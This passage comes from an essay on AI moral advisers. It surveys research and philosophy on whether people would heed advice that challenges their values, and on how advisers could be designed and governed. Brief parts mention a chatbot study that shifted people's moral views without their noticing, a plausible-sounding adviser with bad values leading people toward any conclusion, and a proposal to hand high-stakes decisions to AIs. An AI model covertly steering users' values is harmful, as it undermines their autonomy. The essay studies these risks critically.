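Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that walking people through the arguments might make them more willing to accept their reflective selves' conclusions, but they still expect that people will often be unmoved. An argument that would persuade someone after millions of years of thought with a better mind may not persuade them now. The two compare making such an argument today to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

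The example of the priest shows how hard it is to convey a conclusion to someone who lacks the concepts, but he may already have the relevant values, since he presumably had secrets and enemies. Once he understood what a computer was, and that strangers could read what he wrote on it, he might see the point quickly. A patient adviser could teach him these concepts over months. Someone who understands everything and still doesn't care is a harder case, because more explanation may not help.

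Long explanations are also risky because small chances of error add up. Suppose an adviser leads Ruth from dogs to a startling conclusion in 20 steps, and each step independently has a 95 percent chance of being sound. The chance that all 20 are sound is 36 percent, so she could find every step convincing and still be right to hesitate at the end. An adviser could help by offering several independent arguments for the same conclusion, or by pausing at points where she could act on what she had accepted so far and see whether she was glad she did.

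### If only a few people listen

Wise advice might change the world even if it doesn't change most people's values. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is the more promising route to a very good future. They imagine that a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, comes to the right view, wants to act on it and bargains with everyone else. For instance, people who care about animals could pay a shop to discount alternatives to meat, and the shop's other customers wouldn't have to accept any argument about animal welfare.

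Moral views can also spread through pressure. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the Mormon Church, which ended polygamy in 1890 after its president reported a divine revelation, while the American government was pressing it to do so. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer this as a reason to distrust apparent moral agreement, since people may simply have conformed. Through similar pressure, a few people who took good advice could eventually shift the views of many who would never have taken it, though bad views could spread the same way.

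How much a minority can achieve depends on who holds power. Suppose one person in a hundred would seek out and follow moral correction, and that this is equally true of powerful people. There would be a 1 percent chance that a dictator is such a person, and a 63 percent chance that a ruling group of 100 includes at least one, though that person would still have to bargain with the other 99. Moorhouse and MacAskill name concentrated power as one of the main obstacles to this route. Another is extortion, since a group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless those who do care meet its demands.

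### The case that we would like the advice

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, not just advise on them, once tests have shown that the AIs are trustworthy and good at philosophy. Under this proposal, the AIs should follow the moral facts if there are any. If there are none, they should act on a compromise among the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection, with each theory getting seats in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the share of people who would hold it.

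One objection is that people might hate what the AIs recommend. Bentham's Bulldog gives several answers, including three that don't address whether people would like the advice. One is that people could keep control of the solar system and its neighborhood, where nearly everything they care about is, while the AIs do what is best with the rest of space. Another is that human values will change beyond recognition over long periods anyway, unless someone freezes them, and nobody today would want to live by the values of ancient Egypt. A third is that the future that people would otherwise create might be worse, for example because they might mistreat vast numbers of conscious digital minds. People could accept all three as reasons to tolerate strange advice, or to prefer it to the alternatives, and still find it repellent.

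Two other answers address the worry directly. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if you would pursue some aim after reflecting, you already have a reason to pursue it, just as you have a reason not to drink something you would refuse if you knew it was poisoned. But someone who avoids poison gets what she already wanted, which is to stay alive. The comparison works for mistakes about facts and means, which Carlsmith agrees people can make. It doesn't show that Ruth has the same kind of reason to adopt ends she doesn't have. Carlsmith suspects that idealized values are appealing partly because people confuse these two cases.

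The other direct answer is that few people would reject the advice, since those who believe in moral facts usually want to follow them, and those who don't care about moral facts usually don't believe in any. This may well be true of philosophers, but Bentham's Bulldog offers no evidence about anyone else. A person can also sincerely say she wants to do what is right while assuming she already does.

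Elsewhere in the essay, Bentham's Bulldog predicts that if a superintelligent AI told people that wild animal suffering was a serious problem, most wouldn't care much. This is close to Moorhouse and MacAskill's view, and is part of the reason for wanting AIs to decide and not merely advise. But people who ignore moral advice from AIs seem unlikely to give AIs the power to act on it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already leave the future to later generations whose values will differ from theirs, and that a chief executive might hand over to a more capable successor despite some disagreements. However, people don't have much choice about leaving the future to later generations, and they get to raise the next one.

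### What people say about reflection

Surveys suggest that people like the idea of an AI that reflects. One asked 1,000 Americans, before the release of ChatGPT, about three imaginary AIs smarter than any human: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. Participants saw examples of what people might ask the assistant, including "Is it morally acceptable for me to have an abortion?" They then judged five ways of deciding what instructions each AI should follow, saying both what the AI should do and how much they would trust it. From most to least popular overall, the five were:

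1. Consider many possible outcomes and do what the AI believes is best for society.
2. Ask a wide range of people what they prefer.
3. Do what the AI thinks its users would do "if they had a very long time to think about it" (about as popular as asking a wide range of people).
4. Follow the values of the people using it.
5. Follow whatever instructions the company that made it wants.

People rated an AI that followed the values of their more thoughtful selves above one that followed their present values. They rated following users' values highly for the assistant and the robot but poorly for the government adviser, perhaps because they pictured politicians using it.

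This is limited evidence, because the most popular instruction mentions society's best outcome without specifying whose idea of "best" the AI would use, and people may have assumed it would be theirs. Earlier surveys in the same series support that suspicion. They described seven ways to settle moral disagreements, including democracy, debates between well-meaning experts and thinking for a long time, and participants on average expected every one to lead to the view they already held. Similarly, Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that one of the most common attitudes is to assume that reflection wouldn't change one's views. They also expect many people to find the idea of reflecting on the good confusing, or to see their reflective self as an alien creature.

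A more encouraging result came from asking participants to suppose that a method had led to a conclusion they opposed on abortion. On average, they still agreed that the method would lead to good policy, except when it was agreement among friends and family. So at least in a survey, people can respect a method even when they oppose its conclusion on a subject they care about. But when intelligent, benevolent AIs replaced the people making the decisions, participants no longer agreed on average that the results would be good.

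These questions were all about how society or an AI should work, not whether people would give up something they valued because a wiser version of themselves said so. Ruth could sincerely want AI to follow people's considered judgment but never ask it what her own would be.

### Trusting an artificial moral adviser

In a 2025 paper, Myers and Everett found that people trust moral advice less when they think it comes from an AI. They showed participants the same recommendations from either a human or an AI adviser, including some about life-and-death choices, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers wouldn't find the people hiding with it. Participants were less willing to rely on the AI in future and said they would blame someone more for following its advice than for following a human's. Even when they agreed with the AI, they expected to agree with it less often in future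 than with a human who had said the same thing.

Participants also trusted advisers of either kind much more when they agreed with the advice. Advisers who recommended helping the most people, even at the expense of someone close, earned less trust than those who recommended loyalty, but the difference disappeared once Myers and Everett accounted for whether participants agreed with them. So people seemed to distrust the impartial advisers for disagreeing with them rather than for being impartial, and an adviser that corrects people's values has to disagree with them.

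However, people's stated trust is a poor guide to their behavior. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested whether advice changed people's answers to everyday dilemmas. In one, you have promised to sell your uncle your old laptop for $200, then find that you could get $300 online. Some of the 189 British participants read advice to keep the promise, and others to take the money. GPT-4o wrote the advice, but half the participants believed that a philosopher with a doctorate had written it. People rated the philosopher as more reliable, but advice they attributed to AI influenced their answers just as much. Participants who read the selfish advice gave answers that were about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale.

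In a second experiment, 490 people first asked an AI for advice on other problems, and half of them got deliberately terrible answers. For example, when one person asked how to deal with lazy teammates, the AI suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. People rated this AI far lower, but they followed its later, sensible-sounding advice on a dilemma about as much as people whose AI had given good advice throughout.

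A third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons an AI gave for recommending the selfish choice. Some people got good reasons, some got only a restatement of the dilemma's facts, and the rest got absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. The recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points toward the advice, and good reasons were no more persuasive. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points away from the advice. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if so, defer to it.

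These results complicate the claim that people won't act on moral advice, because people readily changed their answers. But they had little at stake, and the dilemmas set self-interest against promises and fairness. Most people already give weight to all of these, so someone could decide to take the $300 without adopting new values.

The check that people seem to use could also fail badly with superhuman advice. A correct but unfamiliar moral conclusion may sound absurd. If an adviser told Ruth what galaxy Joe told Carlsmith, she would probably react as the participants did to the sentient laptops and shift her views the other way. A plausible-sounding adviser with bad values could lead her in small steps to any conclusion it chose.

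People might trust a more intelligent adviser more, but without good reason. In nine studies reported in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) found that people expect more intelligent agents to be more moral. Participants who read that a breakthrough had made an AI far more intelligent rated it as more moral, and the effect was larger than for a man made far more intelligent by a pill. They also trusted the AI more, but not the man. Myers and Everett warn that today's more capable models may behave better largely because companies have worked hard to make them behave well, and that a more intelligent model without that work might not behave better. People who judge an adviser's morals by its intelligence would miss this difference.

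An adviser's manner may also matter. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people tended to trust a warm chatbot more when little was at stake. When the stakes were high, they saw more moral agency in a competent one, especially if it weighed serious consequences. An adviser might therefore have a better chance of getting Ruth to reconsider her life's work if it sounded careful rather than kind.

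### Taking an adviser's word for it

Many philosophers would object if Ruth changed her values just because an adviser told her to. It seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend or a priest says so, even though it doesn't seem odd to believe a physicist who says that matter has more than four phases.

Alison Hills explains this by distinguishing knowledge from understanding. Someone who takes a moral claim on trust may have a true belief without understanding why it is true, so she can't explain it or work out what to do in a new case. Landes and colleagues list related objections, including that deference stunts people's moral growth, makes them inauthentic and deprives their community of what they would have added to its moral thinking.

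Sarah McGrath points out a puzzle for moral realists. If there are moral facts, it isn't obvious why people shouldn't learn them from experts, as they learn other facts. Part of the answer may be that moral experts are hard to identify when no outcome shows which adviser was right.

Most of these objections seem to disappear if the adviser gives reasons and Ruth judges them for herself. Landes and colleagues compare this to a friend who talks you out of buying an expensive mountain bike by reminding you that you only want to ride five flat miles to work. You can see the point yourself without trusting your friend's taste in bikes, and the reason would be just as good if it came from someone you distrust.

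But their third experiment suggests that offering reasons isn't enough, since people can read good reasons and still be moved only by the recommendation. They may not realize this. Participants who received good reasons were more likely than the others to say that the AI's reasons had made them rethink, but they changed their answers no more than those who received none. Some of a superhuman adviser's reasons may also be too hard for anyone to judge, as galaxy Joe's were, and Ruth would then have to either take its word or ignore it.

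She could also take a middle course that philosophers call partial deference, in which someone else's opinion counts as one reason among others. If an adviser that has often been right about her facts and logic tells her that dogs shouldn't come first, she can become less sure of her priorities, give a little to other causes and keep asking questions until she either understands the argument or finds a flaw in it.

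Even plain deference has something in its favor. The objections to it are mostly about Ruth's growth, authenticity and understanding, but if the adviser is right about pigs, a donation she makes on trust helps them as much as one she fully understands. Their benefit may be less secure, though, because someone who changed her mind on one adviser's word could change it back on another's.

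## Ways to increase the demand for challenge

People's willingness to be challenged can change. Dorison and colleagues reduced selective exposure by correcting people's forecasts of how unpleasant it would be to hear the other side. How an adviser works and when people decide whether to listen might also matter. Most of the proposals come from philosophers and have not been tested with users. The experiments on how people respond to criticism from AI concern diet, money, design work and personal quarrels, and none asked people to reconsider what they ultimately care about.

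### Starting from the person's own standards

People may accept a challenge more readily if it is based on principles they chose themselves. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed software that takes a person's moral principles, or infers them from her answers about particular cases, and ranks her options by how well they fit. They expect the results to sometimes unsettle people. For example, someone who asks for strictly utilitarian advice might be told to give most of her income to charity. She could accept a larger duty to give, settle for a third of her income instead of half, or decide that utilitarianism demands too much.

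In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2020) object that such an adviser treats the person's values as fixed and doesn't encourage her to question them. The assistant they propose, modeled on Socrates, would start with no list of values. It would ask for her reasons and point out vague terms, factual errors and contradictions, then leave the decision to her.

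In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) proposes an adviser that practices "co-reasoning". It keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become. It confronts her with gaps between the values she states, the values she aspires to and what she does.

Suppose Ruth asks all three, "I have $1,000 to give. Which dog shelter should get it?" The table gives invented answers based on each proposal.

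| Adviser | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Artificial moral adviser | "You told me that reducing animal suffering matters most to you. By that standard, a campaign for better pig housing ranks first, and the best dog shelter ranks fourth." |
| Socratic assistant | "Why dogs? If it's because they suffer, does the same reason apply to pigs? What do you mean when you say dogs deserve it more?" |
| Co-reasoning adviser | "Last spring you said you wanted to do more for strangers, but every donation since then has gone to dogs. Has that aim changed, or has it been hard to act on?" |

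If Ruth had told the first adviser that dogs come first, it would have named a shelter. If she had never aspired to anything else, the co-reasoning adviser would have had no gap to point out. Only the Socratic assistant would have questioned a perfectly consistent devotion to dogs. But Lang doubts that a Socratic AI could be free of values, since something has to determine which questions it asks.

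Lang's adviser also has to decide how to respond if Ruth replies that she no longer wants to help strangers. The adviser may have misunderstood her, she may have changed, or she may be making excuses because the aim proved hard. It needs to let her outgrow an aim without helping her excuse her lapses. Lang would have it ask for more explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated. Ruth would then have to show that her values had really changed, but she wouldn't have to defend the new ones.

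In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) expect people to follow the advice that suits them and reject the rest, which would reduce the adviser to "self-reinforcing cheerleading". An adviser that learned from their reactions would give them less and less advice they disliked. Liu and colleagues cite Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he consults a priest whose leanings he knows, he has already half chosen the answer. Ruth would be in the same position when choosing among the three advisers.

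A good question, like a good reason, can help Ruth even if she distrusts whoever asks it. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) imagine a biologist whose colleague jokes that she got her statistics wrong. The biologist thinks back over her draft and finds a real mistake, which she could do only because she knew enough statistics to check.

### A softer tone and a private setting

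Polite criticism seems to provoke less resistance than blunt criticism. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 Americans imagined going against recommended behavior, such as eating fast food after being diagnosed with high blood pressure. They told a chatbot their plan and got a one- or two-sentence correction. The blunt version said what they should and shouldn't do, while the polite version made suggestions, such as "have you considered trying a lighter meal". On seven-point scales, participants rated the polite version less threatening to their freedom (2.00 against 2.75) and more persuasive (3.44 against 2.62).

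People also found the polite version dull. A third version seemed to let a criticism slip out and then corrected itself. This surprised people more than the polite version did, but they felt it threatened their freedom about as much as the blunt one. None of the styles was clearly better at making people stop and think.

In the diet scenario, the imagined person had already decided to eat better, so the chatbot was holding her to her own goal. Politeness might not help as much if the chatbot questioned the goal itself. The closest evidence comes from *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026), a study of moral advice. In the study, 200 people saw pairs of replies to forum users who had asked whether they were in the wrong. Both replies said the user was in the wrong, but an AI had rewritten one of them to engage more with the user's point of view.

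People rated rewritten replies to a forum user 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale when a human had written the original, but only 0.13 points higher when an AI had. Overall, they also thought the user would be more likely to listen to the rewritten replies, and they were more willing to take their own problems to the writer. The small gain for AI replies suggests that assistants already have much of the tone people like, so softening it further may not increase demand much. Participants were also reading criticism of someone else, which is easier to appreciate than criticism of oneself.

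Developers could also remove this receptive manner by accident. When Isley and colleagues made human replies more receptive, common tests scored them as more sycophantic, even though 97.9 percent kept the same verdict. Simply telling a model to be more receptive can make it give in to the user, but the researchers largely avoided this by having the model form its own judgment first.

Privacy might also increase demand, by removing the risk of embarrassment or of losing friends. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, describe CONSIDER, a prototype that lets one person argue with an AI about subjects such as abortion, immigration or war.

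1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to something concrete.
2. An AI asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for her to correct.
3. A second AI uses the summary to write a profile of an opponent, including commitments the opponent won't give up.
4. A third argues from that profile. It also asks her questions and tries to separate disputes about facts from disputes about values.
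5. Other AIs analyze the conversation, including where the two sides agreed and how seriously she took the counterarguments.

Settling the opponent's views in advance is meant to stop the AI from drifting toward the user's views. The goal is for the user to understand her own values better, whether or not she changes them. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues follow John Stuart Mill, who argued that an opposing view may be true, be partly true, or at least teach people why they hold their own views.

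Hohnen-Ford and colleagues haven't yet measured how CONSIDER affects its users. Sixteen experts who tried it in February 2026 worried that people might treat the conversation as a contest, become more entrenched in their views, or come to prefer it to arguing with other people. CONSIDER also reaches only people who choose to open it. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues suggest that ordinary assistants could switch into a similar mode when a contested moral topic comes up, which would reach people who would never look for such a tool.

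### Agreeing now to a challenge later

Someone who would decline to hear a challenge today may agree to hear it next month. Economists model this by supposing that people discount everything in the future, say by half. Suppose Ruth would feel 6 units of discomfort on the day she heard the case against her priorities and gain 10 units of benefit later. If the conversation is today, it is worth (0.5 × 10) − 6 = −1 to her, so she declines. If it is next month, the discomfort is also in the future, so the conversation is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2, and she agrees.

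When the day arrives, the conversation is worth −1 again, so she will cancel unless canceling carries a penalty. Having to explain herself to a friend might be enough.

This approach has worked for retirement saving. The economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi studied employees who had turned down advice to save more immediately. When these employees were offered a plan to save more out of future pay raises, 78 percent joined, and most stayed through several raises. But they presumably already agreed that saving was good for them. If Ruth is certain that dogs should come first, she expects no benefit from the conversation and will decline it even if it is scheduled for later.

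People may also agree to be challenged but exempt what they care about most. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), designers could mark things they no longer wanted an AI to push back on. Eleven used this option to protect ideas they already had, such as building a chatbot, and one participant protected a principle, "prioritize efficiency". They were designing products rather than examining their own values, but Ruth might similarly agree to be challenged about everything except dogs.

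Asking users to rate advice long after they receive it can improve an assistant's training, and could also make them more willing to listen. A year after Ruth reluctantly sold the donated van on her AI adviser's suggestion, it might ask whether she was glad she did. If she was often glad of advice she had disliked, she would have a reason to listen to the next unwelcome suggestion, at least on practical matters.

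### What an assistant does by default

People who never ask for a challenge will get one only if an assistant offers it by default. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) contains draft instructions for this, which the author calls very tentative. The assistant would normally answer the question asked. For an unusually consequential decision, it might ask whether the person should gather more information, involve others or consider more options. It could also openly raise an ethical consideration the person had missed.

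In one example, a legislative aide asks which health bills should be priorities for a senator who wants bills that can pass and will be popular in her state. The assistant recommends bills that meet those criteria. It separately mentions that a bill on pandemic preparedness could matter enormously, though it won't win many votes. In another example, an OpenAI executive is about to divide computing power among teams, and the assistant asks whether such an important decision should depend on who argues best in a meeting. When the author put such scenarios to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, they often went straight to a detailed analysis of the question as asked.

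The draft also tells the assistant to withhold a remark if the user would probably find it preachy or frustrating, and suggests asking whether the user would be thankful for the challenge, "either now or in hindsight". These instructions can conflict because Ruth might hate a question about pigs today and be grateful for it in five years. If the assistant gives more weight to her likely annoyance, it will present the fewest challenges to the people least willing to hear them.

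In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill describes a spectrum from an AI that is a tool and only obeys to one that pursues goals entirely its own, and he wants assistants to move somewhat further along it than they are now. When someone brings an AI an ethical dilemma, he would prefer that it help them reflect on their values rather than work out what they most want to hear. But he thinks it would be a mistake, at least for now, for the AI to tell people that a particular moral theory is true.

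MacAskill's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised a safety argument for keeping AI close to a neutral tool like a hammer, which is that an AI with no view of how the world should be has less reason to seek power. MacAskill added that if developers had given it no agenda, any attempt to manipulate people would clearly show that something had gone wrong. He takes the argument seriously, but suspects that an AI trained on the writing of people with goals may acquire goals anyway, and that it would be safer to give it good ones. He regards this as an open empirical question.

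### Who decides which values get challenged

Wiblin also said that many people would find it creepy for an AI to weigh their requests against its own plan to make them better people. Those who didn't mind might simply share its developer's values.

Someone has to choose an adviser's values, even if the adviser works from the user's own principles. Giubilini and Savulescu would have a panel of experts set basic "moral filters" to stop the adviser from recommending, for example, theft or murder. Liu and colleagues reply that every filter favors some moral views over others. For example, a rule against racial discrimination could conflict with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses. They also expect that only governments and large companies could afford to build a general moral adviser, and that either might use it for its own ends.

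Another worry is that an adviser could change people's values without their consent. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* tested this on 53 young adults in Hong Kong. They rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above the midpoint and raise those below it. On average, low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later, while high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. People found this chatbot no less likable than one that discussed neutral subjects.

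Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people repeat them, whatever a chatbot says. The neutral condition was a poor check on this because its ratings averaged 5.4, though the researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. If the result holds, people can't protect their values just by noticing when an AI is trying to change them.

In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) rejects most proposals for improving people morally with technology because they disregard autonomy. Lara thinks AI should strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves instead of steering what they do.

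One reply is that no adviser can avoid influencing people. Lang points out that advertisers, friends and politicians already influence people, often without their consent, and an assistant that always accepts Ruth's priorities probably strengthens them. But it doesn't follow from some influence being unavoidable that a company is entitled to choose which way to push millions of people.

Consent in advance answers more of the objection. Ruth could choose how often her adviser challenges her and on what subjects, and Lang suggests that advisers should influence people as little as possible unless they ask for more. Her consent can't be fully informed, because she can't know how an argument she has never heard will affect her. She should therefore be able to withdraw it, though she could then do so just when an argument starts to trouble her. People who never consent would also go unchallenged,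 and they may need the challenge most.

A developer could also have the assistant challenge every moral view equally hard. It would ask Ruth why dogs come first, and ask a strict utilitarian why her own child shouldn't come first. This prevents the company from favoring its own side, but it doesn't guarantee better views. Suppose 70 people in 100 are right about some moral question, and the challenge changes the minds of 10 percent on each side. Seven people give up the right view and three adopt it, so 66 are now right. To help, the challenge would have to change the minds of mistaken people at more than 2.3 times the rate it changes the minds of people who are right. Equal challenge works much better where most people are wrong. If only 30 had been right at the start, the number would have risen to 34.

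Strict symmetry would also mean giving opponents of slavery the best arguments for slavery. Few developers would want that, but once they exclude some views, they are again deciding which values to challenge.

### Organizations that require dissent

An organization can require its members to hear objections whether or not they want to. For centuries, the Catholic Church appointed an official, popularly known as the devil's advocate, to argue against proposed saints. Before the board approves each year's budget, Ruth's shelter could require someone to present the best case for spending the money elsewhere. No one would have to volunteer for the unpopular job or take the blame for doing it.

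The drawback is that people respond differently to someone who is only playing a part. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who sincerely disagreed did more to stimulate good thinking than assigned devil's advocates did. The assigned advocates could even lead people to come up with more support for the view they already held. The experiments concerned group decisions, not members' deepest values.

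Calvert's argument about biased advisers may partly explain the difference. A devil's advocate would object to any budget, so the board can learn whether a particular budget is bad only by weighing the advocate's arguments, and it has to be willing to do that.

An AI instructed to disagree is much like an assigned advocate. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), groups reasoned about moral questions with a supportive AI teammate, a contrarian one or none. Groups with the contrarian AI scored 0.77 on how well they backed up or qualified their claims, about the same as groups with no AI (0.76) and lower than groups with the supportive AI (0.86). These scores don't show whether anyone reconsidered a view, but they give no evidence that automatic opposition improves people's reasoning.

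An AI that gave its own verdict, and objected only when it found something wrong, would be closer to a sincere dissenter. The shelter's board would have more reason to take an objection seriously if the AI had approved the last four budgets. But the board would decide what to ask the AI, and might never ask whether a dog shelter was the right thing to fund.
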